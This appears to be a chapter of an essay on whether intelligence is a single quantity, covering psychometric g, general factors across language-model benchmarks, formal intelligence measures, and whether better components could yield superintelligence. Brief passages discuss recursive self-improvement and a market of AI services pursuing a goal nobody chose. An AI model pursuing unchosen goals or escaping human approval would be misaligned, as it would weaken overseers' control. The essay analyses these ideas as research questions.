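Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single thing in the mind that causes the pattern. Spearman thought there was such a thing and compared it to mental energy. Others have proposed that the cause is the speed of nerve signals or a particular brain network. But *g* might only summarise abilities, as a consumer price index summarises thousands of prices without causing them.

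Finding a general factor in test scores can't settle whether intelligence is one quantity. If all the tests in a set correlate positively with each other, their first principal component must give every test a positive weight. The factor summarizes those correlations but doesn't show what produced them.

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that correlations between test scores could arise with no general ability at all. In his model, the mind has *N* small, independent elements, and a person may be good or bad at each one. Each test draws on a random selection of elements, and a person's score is the sum of their abilities on those elements. One test uses a share *p*₁ of the elements and another uses *p*₂.

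- The tests use *Np*₁ and *Np*₂ elements. If each element has a variance of 1, these are also the variances of the two scores.
- By chance, the tests have about *Np*₁*p*₂ elements in common. Only these make the scores vary together, so this is their covariance.
- The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances: *Np*₁*p*₂ / √(*Np*₁ × *Np*₂) = √(*p*₁*p*₂).

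With 1,000 elements, a test that uses 400 and a test that uses 500 will share about 200. Their correlation is 200 / √(400 × 500), or 0.45, which is close to the average for real tests. Yet nothing in this imaginary mind is general, since being good at one element doesn't predict being good at another.

If a single cause lay behind all the scores, the correlation between two tests would be the product of each test's correlation with that cause. Thomson's formula, √(*p*₁*p*₂), is also a product of one number for each test, √*p*₁ × √*p*₂. In 2009 David Bartholomew, Ian Deary and Martin Lawn showed that no statistical test on the scores can distinguish the two models.

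Thomson's model can be tested with evidence other than test scores. It requires each test to use nearly half of the mind's elements, chosen at random, so a brain injury that destroyed many elements should damage every ability to some degree. S.A. and P.R., the two patients who lost most of their language but still understood pictures of events, do not fit that prediction. Random selection also can't produce broad abilities such as memory. For those, the elements must come in clusters, with similar tests drawing on the same clusters.

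Two later theories also do without a single cause. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. The mathematics comes from ecological models of species that benefit each other. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, holds that every test requires some specialised processes and some general ones, such as keeping attention on the goal. The general processes act as a bottleneck, so a person with excellent spatial skills will still fail a spatial puzzle after losing track of the instructions. These general processes seem much like the work of the brain's multiple-demand network.

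Each theory implies a different strategy for an engineer. If *g* is one mechanism, improving it would improve everything. If Thomson was right, the engineer would have to improve a great many elements, each of which matters little. Mutualism suggests improving a few skills early and letting the benefit spread as the system learns. Process overlap theory suggests widening the bottleneck, which would help only until the specialised processes became the limit.

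All four theories explain why people differ, which is a narrower question than how thinking works. Reading a test depends on having working eyes, but nearly everyone has two, so the number of eyes a person has would hardly show up in a factor analysis. Similarly, a mechanism that every human brain has in equal measure could be essential to intelligence and contribute nothing to *g*.

### The general factor in language models

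To look for a general factor in AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. The earliest results disagreed on whether such a factor exists. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models, which remained after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 models on the public repository Hugging Face. Scores rose together on all 12 tests, which covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Models with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac called it "artificial general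 ability" rather than "intelligence" because a model may do well on such tests by having learned the material. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes a similar analysis of 156 models and ten benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the factor has changed over time. He gathered published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half were missing, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on the new ones. Only 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among those 19, one component accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than *g* does in people.

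He then left out the science benchmark, which allowed him to include a few more models, and divided them by release date:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share covered by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

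Krakauer interprets this as the rise and fall of a general factor. In 2023 every lab was building larger versions of the same kind of model, so all abilities improved together. Later the labs' methods diverged, and some trained models to reason at length before answering, which helps more with hard mathematics than with recalling facts.

The last figure is weak evidence for this story because it comes from only four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still cover about 60% of the variation on average, by chance. Krakauer says the data are too few to confirm a second factor in this period. The best models were also close to full marks on several benchmarks by then. When every model scores between 90 and 95%, small chance differences decide their order, and correlations fall whether or not the underlying abilities have become less related. Also, when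 he added models one at a time to a growing pool instead of splitting them into periods, the first component's share never dropped below 90%.

The high figures are also open to doubt, because developers train their models on much the same text from the internet and know which benchmarks their customers will look at. Newer models are also better at nearly everything, which can make scores correlate, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age. To allow for this, Krakauer estimated how much each score would rise with release date alone, then analysed what was left. Release date accounted for 47 to 72% of the variation, depending on the benchmark. The first component covered 77% of the remaining variation, compared with 90% before the adjustment, so steady improvement explains some of the general factor but not most of it.

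He also removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. He concluded that models gain one kind of ability partly at the expense of another, such as knowledge at the expense of programming. But removing the general factor itself produces much of this result, because a model that is above its own general level on some tests must be below it on others. For five tests with roughly equal weights, this forces an average correlation of about −0.25, and he found −0.24. Individual pairs of tests are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests that models, like people, have broad abilities beneath the general one.

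### Is the factor only a measure of size?

Language models, unlike people, can differ in size a thousandfold. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the general factor reflects these differences in size. The thesis analyses 4,395 models on 19 kinds of reasoning puzzle. The standard method found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles share. Models with more parameters scored higher on this factor, and size alone could account for about 47% of the differences in those scores.

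When Kearns included model size in the analysis, it found two main factors of similar importance, covering 41% and 36%, and a smaller third factor, instead of a single dominant one. Simple tasks such as counting objects and working out dates depended mainly on one of the two main factors. Sarcasm and common-sense judgments about causes depended on the other, which appeared only in larger models. The third factor covered puzzles that require keeping track of many changes in order. Kearns concludes that the single general ability was an illusion created by model size.

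The results don't support a claim that strong. The analysis that included size also rescaled the scores, to allow for the way they level off near zero and full marks. When Kearns rescaled them without including size, the dominant factor split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so most of the split came from the rescaling. In a simpler check, something general remained after removing the effect of size. The average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the same as between mental tests in people.

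Even if size explained the whole factor, machines could still have more of one quantity, because engineers can increase size and scores on nearly every test increase with it. The result would, however, count against a single reasoning ability inside the model. A larger model trained on more text could be learning thousands of separate skills, as in Thomson's picture, and getting better at most of them at once. It could have partly different neurons for grammar and for physics, as Han and colleagues found, and still score higher on both than a smaller model.

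None of these studies puts people and machines on the same scale. The weights that best summarise differences between people are calculated from people's scores, and those for models from models' scores. The two sets can't simply be swapped, because a skill that indicates broader ability in a person may not do so in a machine. For example, a person who multiplies eight-digit numbers instantly is probably clever in other ways, but a calculator that does it isn't.

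### Beating another mind without a scale

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, denies that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody could rank a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and four other animals by intelligence. Squirrels remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which people can't do, but they do badly at much else. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects machines to think in many new ways, each better than ours at something, but he doesn't expect one machine to be better at everything, because engineers can never optimise every feature of a design at once.

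Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the argument more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, so anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much each one counts. They write that one reasonable set of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable set might give it a very different score. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failings in ways that no person does. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle has made a ridiculous error by human standards, but people fall for optical illusions that wouldn't affect a machine.

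In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No". They also grant that greater intelligence may run into bottlenecks and may not always bring greater power, but they deny that any of this protects people. They point out that animal intelligence isn't a single number either, and humans still far outstrip chimpanzees.

They are right that one mind can be ahead of another without a common scale. Here are some invented scores for three systems on three tasks:

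| | Proving theorems | Repairing pipes | Diagnosing illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| System B | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| System C | 40 | 85 | 60 |

A beats B on every task, so A has the higher total whatever weight each task gets. Whether A beats C depends on the weights. If the tasks count equally, A averages 80 and C about 62. If repairing pipes counts for 80% of the total and the other tasks for 10% each, C wins by 78 to 73. Mathematicians call a ranking like this, in which only some pairs have a definite winner, a partial order.

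The usual definitions of superintelligence require the kind of lead that A has over B. Genewein and colleagues, for example, require a lead in virtually every domain and don't mention a scale. Kelly's list of animals shows that many pairs of minds have no definite winner, but some pairs may still have one. A squirrel's abilities are also poor evidence of what engineers could build if they set out to leave no gaps.

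His point about trade-offs is stronger, but it applies to designs with the same resources. A smartphone takes worse pictures than the best professional camera, but it still outperforms a typical camera, calculator and road atlas of 1990 at their own tasks. Likewise, a machine with vastly more computation than a brain could be worse than specialised programs at every task and still be better than people at all of them. Abilities also mostly rise together in both people and models, and this positive manifold counts against the idea that gaining one ability usually means losing another.

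Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer a better reason for doubt. A mind built so differently from ours, they argue, will probably always have some blind spots. They think a system that is superhuman in many ways and deficient in others is much more likely than one that beats us at practically everything. This is a prediction, and better machines could prove it wrong. Even if it is right, it is little comfort. In 2007 researchers in Kyoto reported that a young chimpanzee beat university students at remembering where numbers had flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second. People still control what happens to chimpanzees, because people are better at the things that give them control, such as planning, making tools and cooperating in large groups.

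The chimpanzee comparison shows that a large gap can exist below us, but not how far intelligence can go beyond ours. Kelly asks why the maximum shouldn't be human intelligence, or something slightly higher. Machines have far surpassed the best human players at chess and Go, so for some abilities, at least, the maximum is well above the human level.

### A scale made by weighting every task

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a single scale that is meant to cover every possible mind. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, give the formula as

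Υ(π) = Σ *w*(μ) × *V*(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. Each μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that rewards the agent for doing well. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w* is how much that environment counts. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.

The score depends heavily on the weights. Legg and Hutter weight each environment by 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simpler environments therefore count for more. An environment that needs a 10-digit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs a 20-digit program.

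Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 3 and 5 digits, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. One agent expects a reward of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other, and a rival expects 0.5 and 1.0:

- The agent scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.119.
- Its rival scores 0.5/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.094.

The agent comes out as more intelligent. If both environments counted equally, the totals would be 1.1 and 1.5, and the rival would win.

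Legg and Hutter based their choice on the old principle of preferring simple explanations to complicated ones. But that principle doesn't fully determine the weights. The shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language, and a language can have a short command for almost anything. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this makes the measure subjective, because the choice of language can give a bad agent a high score or a good agent a low one. Also, no program can calculate *K* in general, so researchers can only approximate the score.

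Leike and Hutter also proved that, across all the environments a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. However foolish an agent is, some environment rewards exactly what it does. A machine can therefore be better than people at every task only if the tasks come from a limited list, and somebody has to choose that list. The choice isn't entirely arbitrary, because people who disagree about how much medicine matters compared with engineering can still agree that both belong on the list and that a game which rewards walking into walls doesn't.

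Oldenburg and colleagues call the belief that intelligence is one universal capacity "realism" and its denial "pluralism". They argue that researchers often read the same results differently because they hold one of these views without saying so. When larger models do better on many benchmarks, a realist sees progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist sees improvement on many separate benchmarks. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have walked, a method that would fail in a forest full of obstacles. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same path-finding problem in different ways, while a pluralist would say that only a human observer would call it the same problem. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that pluralism has an awkward consequence, because if every way of surviving counts as intelligent in its own setting,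 then nearly every living thing is intelligent, and calling one intelligent no longer distinguishes it from the others.

### General or universal?

Two of the best-known researchers in AI argued publicly about this in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to the people who have it. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory or go through them fast enough.

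Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, as the "no free lunch" theorem implies. By "general" he meant that a system could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought brains and today's large models come close to this. Although people play chess badly, he was more impressed that they had invented it, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

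Hassabis and LeCun were mostly talking about different things. Hassabis was describing what a mind could do eventually, and LeCun what it can do well. A person with a pencil and enough paper could follow Deep Blue's program by hand, so in Hassabis's sense that person can do whatever Deep Blue did. But Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, and a person who took a minute over each would need about 380 years to match one second of its work. Speed and memory matter more to a claim about superintelligence than what is possible in unlimited time. LeCun's example therefore supports the case for superintelligence, because if people are specialised and slow even at games they invented, a machine has plenty of room to do better.

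LeCun doesn't think language models will be that machine. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that in 2026 LeCun said they aren't intelligent at all, because real intelligence shows in solving new problems without training for them, not in knowledge or practised skill. This is close to what psychologists call fluid reasoning. It comes in degrees, since some people need fewer hints than others to solve an unfamiliar problem, so a machine could have more of it than any person does.

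## Would better parts add up to a mind far beyond the human one?

Steps 4 and 5 of the argument from parts are that machines escape the limits of biology and that artificial minds could therefore far exceed ours. Machines do escape several of those limits, some by a factor of a million or more. Whether this produces a far better mind depends on how much those limits constrain thinking, and on what happens when some abilities improve much more than others.

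### Limits that machines escape

| | Human brain | Digital machine |
|---|---|---|
| How often a component can act | A neuron fires up to about 200 times a second | A processor runs through about 2 billion cycles a second |
| How fast signals travel | Up to about 120 metres a second | Up to about 300 million metres a second |
| Size | About 1.4 kilograms, to fit inside a skull | One or more buildings full of chips |
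| Working memory | About four items at a time | Hundreds of thousands of words |
| Passing on everything it has learned | Impossible, and even a part takes years of teaching | Copying a file |

The figures for neurons and nerve signals come from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, Shulman's co-author on the argument from evolution. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, repeats them, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints his list of ten advantages that digital minds would have over ours. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, gives a somewhat different speed for nerve signals, at most 75 metres a second, which would make a machine's signals about four million times as fast.

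Slow signals also limit how large a brain can usefully be. Suppose any part of a mind must be able to send a signal to any other part and receive a reply within a hundredth of a second. If signals travel at 120 metres a second, no two parts can be more than 60 centimetres apart. At the speed of light they can be 1,500 kilometres apart, so even the largest data centre is well within the limit.

Slow neurons also limit how many steps a brain can take in a row. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and people recognise a face in about half a second, which leaves time for roughly a hundred responses in sequence. *Plenty of Room Above Us* points out that brains therefore rely on doing many things in parallel, while a machine can do that and also take many steps in a row quickly.

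Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, each of which grows as computers improve. Such minds can take in and produce information faster, think faster, and hold more in memory. They can move to better hardware, and people can copy them exactly, memories included. The copies can also pool what they learn. Each copy calculates how its connection strengths should change based on its experience, and all the copies then apply the average change. Developers already do this across the chips that train a model, though most models stop learning once training ends.

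Fast communication may have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep, compact ideas about the world partly because slow speech forces them to summarise. A machine that can transmit everything has less need to work out what matters. Training on human writing seems to pass on many of our summaries, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

Most figures in the table describe components, and a mind built from components a million times faster need not think a million times faster. A large language model carries out many billions of operations for each token, and commercial models usually write dozens to a few hundred tokens a second, roughly 20 to 100 times as fast as people talk. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives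 AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

Some of these improvements do not require intelligence to have parts. Engineers can run a whole mind faster or copy it without knowing how it works inside. Enlarging only its memory, however, requires that the rest of the mind can use the extra capacity.

### Faster, more numerous or better

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, though it isn't necessarily faster.

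Bostrom imagined a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a brain, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem almost motionless to such a mind. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, which the mind would experience as more than an hour. It would make quick progress on mathematics but very little on work that required waiting for physical events.

A collective improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best at work that divides into separate pieces. Genewein and colleagues note that people can exchange only a little information at a time, so large organisations need layers of managers. An artificial chief executive might talk to every employee directly. But Genewein and colleagues also note that today's groups of AI agents gain mainly from working in parallel, because most of their "specialists" are the same general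 model with different instructions.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss one error in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. Three copies of one model may all miss an error for the same reason, and then the second and third reviews add nothing.

Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to describe, because people can't list the ideas they are unable to have. Bostrom pointed to the difference between humans and other apes, which would remain even if a chimpanzee's brain ran faster. He thought each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two.

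### Can people extend the method?

Before a machine can be far better than us it has to be somewhat better, and the method that produced a human-level machine might stop at the human level. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made this the central premise of his argument. He called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Leaving out his qualifications about timing, the argument runs:

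1. People will create AI at the human level, using an extendible method.
2. They will extend the method and get an AI that exceeds every human.
3. That AI will be better than people at designing AI, so it will design a better one, which will design a better one still.
4. The series will lead to an AI far beyond the human level.

Step 3 comes from the statistician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can.

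Some ways of making a human-level mind are not extendible. Reproduction makes such minds, but Chalmers joked that better sex would not produce geniuses. According to a New Atlantis report on one of his talks, he did not count brain emulation as extendible either. A more accurate emulation only gets closer to the original person. Its owners could still run it faster and copy it, which would give them what Bostrom calls speed and collective superintelligence, but not quality superintelligence.

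So far, developers have made each generation of models more capable by training them with more computation, more data and better methods. It is less clear how far this will continue. Genewein and colleagues write that ability might grow in proportion to the computation available, or that each equal gain in ability might need ten times as much computation as the last. They also report an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade, after which models would have to learn more from their own results. That requires a reliable way to tell good results from bad, which is easy in Go but hard in most other work.

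Step 3 also needs the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in the ability to design intelligence. Suppose each generation of machines is 10% better at design than the one before. After 49 generations, the latest will be more than 100 times as good as the first. Now suppose design gets harder as machines improve, so that each generation manages only half the percentage gain of the last: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. However many generations follow, no machine will be more than about 21% better than the first. Self-improvement alone therefore doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

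The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a post for IEET, a technology think tank, complained that Chalmers had refused to define his levels of AI in a talk and had given no reason for any of his premises. The published paper defines the levels and argues for its premises, though it argues for most of them only briefly. In his reply to critics, Chalmers (2012) kept to the cautious conclusion that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build them.

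### Ten abilities, and one that scored zero

An AI could improve greatly on average and still be held back by one weak ability. To look for such weaknesses, Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on the ten abilities in their definition of AGI. Each ability counts for up to 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
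| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got only 4 points for working memory, even though it could take in a long book at once. It got full marks for text but did badly with images and failed completely with sounds. It scored zero for storing memories because its connection strengths stopped changing when training ended, so it could not learn anything lasting from a conversation.

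In August 2026, the Hendrycks team's website listed no model newer than GPT-5, which is more than a year old. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people may one day date the creation of AGI to that model. Scoring it on the ten abilities would help test that suggestion.

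The choice of ten abilities is partly a matter of convenience. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) divides human cognition differently for the same purpose, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the ten to two. Hendrycks and colleagues also say the abilities depend on one another. Following a film, for example, takes vision, hearing and working memory together. They compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest component, and warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia.

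An ordinary average ignores this problem, because a high score on one ability makes up for a low score on another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore uses a whole family of averages. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, each is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores, replaces it. The coherence score is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

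Take a system with only two abilities, which scores 90 on one and 10 on the other:

| *p* | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M*ₚ | 50 | 40 | 30 | 22.5 | 18 |

These average about 32 over the whole range. A system that scored 50 on both abilities would get 50 for every value of *p*, so its coherence score would be 50.

Fourati gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58, a point above the published total, and a coherence score of 24. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30% would add only three points to the average but lift the coherence score to about 55. If the coherence score is a good guide to capability, developers should work on a system's worst ability first.

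But the 24 depends on an arbitrary value. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one ten-thousandth of a percent. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 36. The measure also treats every ability as indispensable, and people with brain injuries show that this is too strict. Henry Molaison lost almost all ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet his IQ was still above average. He could hold a conversation and solve puzzles, but he could not have held a job that required remembering the previous week, and he needed care for the rest of his life.

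GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest how much one weakness can matter. According to Business Standard, the model scored 62.7% on the standard test, which discards its reasoning after every move, and nearly 100% in a setup that let it keep that reasoning.

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, thinks long-term memory is the only one of GPT-5's gaps that needs a breakthrough, and expects most of the others to close through ordinary engineering. In ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("Artificial general intelligence is coming in 2028"), he gave a 50% chance that some model would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

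### What a slow step costs

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for an experiment. A machine that thinks 1,000 times as fast does the thinking in about five and a half minutes, but the experiment still takes 10 hours. The project becomes only about 9.9 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking could not make it more than 10 times as fast. If thinking took up 99 of the 100 hours, the same machine would make the project about 91 times as fast.

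The result therefore depends heavily on how much of the work is thinking. Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only fifty times faster, which implies that thinking now takes up about 98% of their time. If thinking took up half their time, they would make progress less than twice as fast.

The same arithmetic applies to a software company. Suppose AI tools make coding 2.8 times as fast, but coding is only 36% of the work behind a release. The rest includes deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. The company could then release software only about 30% more often, and even instant coding would raise the rate by only about 56%.

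A real company might not follow the formula exactly, because writing more code differs from finishing the same code sooner. Some of the extra code might make releases larger, and some might not be worth releasing.

Engineers can also speed up the slow steps. Once the 90 hours of thinking have shrunk to minutes, making the thinking another thousand times faster would save almost no time, but cutting the experiment from ten hours to one would make the whole project about 92 times as fast as it was at first. Companies would then have a strong reason to speed up experiments. Genewein and colleagues expect the same in the economy, where jobs that still need people would become bottlenecks and the pressure to automate them would rise.

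A faster thinker can also change what work it does. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson observed that people with faster computers usually take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A machine with thousands of hours to think between experiments might plan one very informative experiment instead of the ten that people would run.

Some steps will still be hard to speed up. A doctor who wants to know whether patients survive for five years has to wait five years, unless some earlier sign predicts it reliably. Genewein and colleagues point out that building things takes time and energy however clever the builder is, and that even researchers who work entirely on computers have to wait for large experiments to run.

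### Many small tools or a few deep insights

If intelligence comes in parts, their number and size could affect how suddenly superintelligence arrives. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson thought a capable mind is mostly a large collection of knowledge and modest tools, which many people would improve and sell to one another. Progress might be fast, but it would be spread across the economy, and no single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how minds work could matter more than all the rest. A small team that found them might build a machine that improved itself beyond everyone else's before anyone could react.

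Suppose developers have to improve their machines about 150-fold. If this takes 1,000 small discoveries that each make the machine 0.5% better, a team that is ten discoveries ahead has a machine only about 5% better than its rivals'. If it takes five discoveries that each make the machine 2.7 times as good, a team that is one discovery ahead has a machine 2.7 times as good as its rivals'.

Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly right. Yudkowsky's view fits the fact that one general method, training large networks, works for text, images, speech and games. But the method took enormous amounts of data and computing power, which came from many suppliers, and several companies now have similar models. Hanson's view also fits a report by Genewein and colleagues that the steady gains in training efficiency have come largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer,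 the type of network behind today's language models.

Their debate also shows that a mind can have many parts without needing many discoveries. A language model contains a vast number of separate facts and skills, as Hanson would expect, but it acquired them through a single training method, so its developers did not have to invent each one. If somebody discovered a much better method, a machine could gain thousands of small tools at once.

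### Superhuman services without an agent

A collection of superhuman parts might never become one mind. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI was developing as a growing range of services, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Each does a limited job and stops. Some services could develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single machine rewriting itself. Together the services could do everything expected of a superintelligence, and none of them would need long-term goals.

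Suppose a city wants a new bridge. One service proposes designs, another estimates the cost, and a third, trained by other developers, looks for flaws. Officials compare the results and choose. Each service may do its job far better than any engineer could, but none of them has the goal of getting the bridge built.

This would be a safer way to build superhuman ability, but it competes with systems that act on their own. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that such systems would drive out those that only give advice, because customers want the job done and because a system that chooses its own actions can also choose what to learn from. Amdahl's formula supports his point, since a person who has to approve every step soon becomes the slowest part of the job. The market has so far moved as Branwen predicted. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as able to fill out forms, build websites and fix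 software largely on its own once it has a goal.

Genewein and colleagues cite the theory of group agency, under which a company can have aims that none of its members has. A market of AI services might likewise come to pursue a goal that nobody chose, even if each service did only its own limited job.

### Is there anything people could never understand?

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, denies that a quality superintelligence is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. In his view, a machine could think faster and remember more than we do, but we could eventually understand any explanation it had.

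Deutsch argues from a fact about computers, which is that a simple one with enough time and memory can run any program the most powerful one can. He thinks minds are similar, and that a mind either has a limited range or can explain everything. He compares this to number systems. Roman numerals run out of letters for very large numbers, but ten digits can write any whole number once a digit's value depends on its position. That small improvement turned a limited system into a universal one. He thinks our ancestors crossed a similar line and that there is no further line to cross. If an explanation needs more speed or memory than our brains have, we can add computers and paper.

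The weak point is the step from running a program to understanding it. With enough paper, a person could follow instructions to carry out every operation of a mind much cleverer than their own, and still might have no idea what that mind was thinking. Deutsch could reply that the person would only need to learn the mind's explanation, not carry out the operations that produced it. But whether people could learn every explanation is the point in dispute, and the comparison with numerals doesn't settle it.

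An explanation might also be too long for anyone to take in. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² must share a colour. The proof took up 200 terabytes, which would take someone about 250,000 years to read day and night at 250 words a minute. Deutsch might say that a list of cases is not an explanation and that a short explanation may exist, but some facts may not have one.

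Differences in method can also be larger than any difference in speed. Suppose one thinker solves a problem in 10,000 steps and another needs 10^30. Even if the second worked a trillion times as fast, it would take 100 trillion times as long. People could learn the better method once somebody had found it, as Deutsch would point out, but a machine that kept finding such methods first would stay ahead.

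Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory may be enough for superintelligence. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, a superintelligence has to beat a team of roughly ten thousand experts working for ten years, who together put in 100,000 years of work. A thousand copies of one expert-level mind, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, would put in the same amount in one year, even if they never had a thought that a person could not follow. To get as much done as the experts, the copies would have to divide the work among themselves, catch one another's mistakes, and avoid long waits for experiments.
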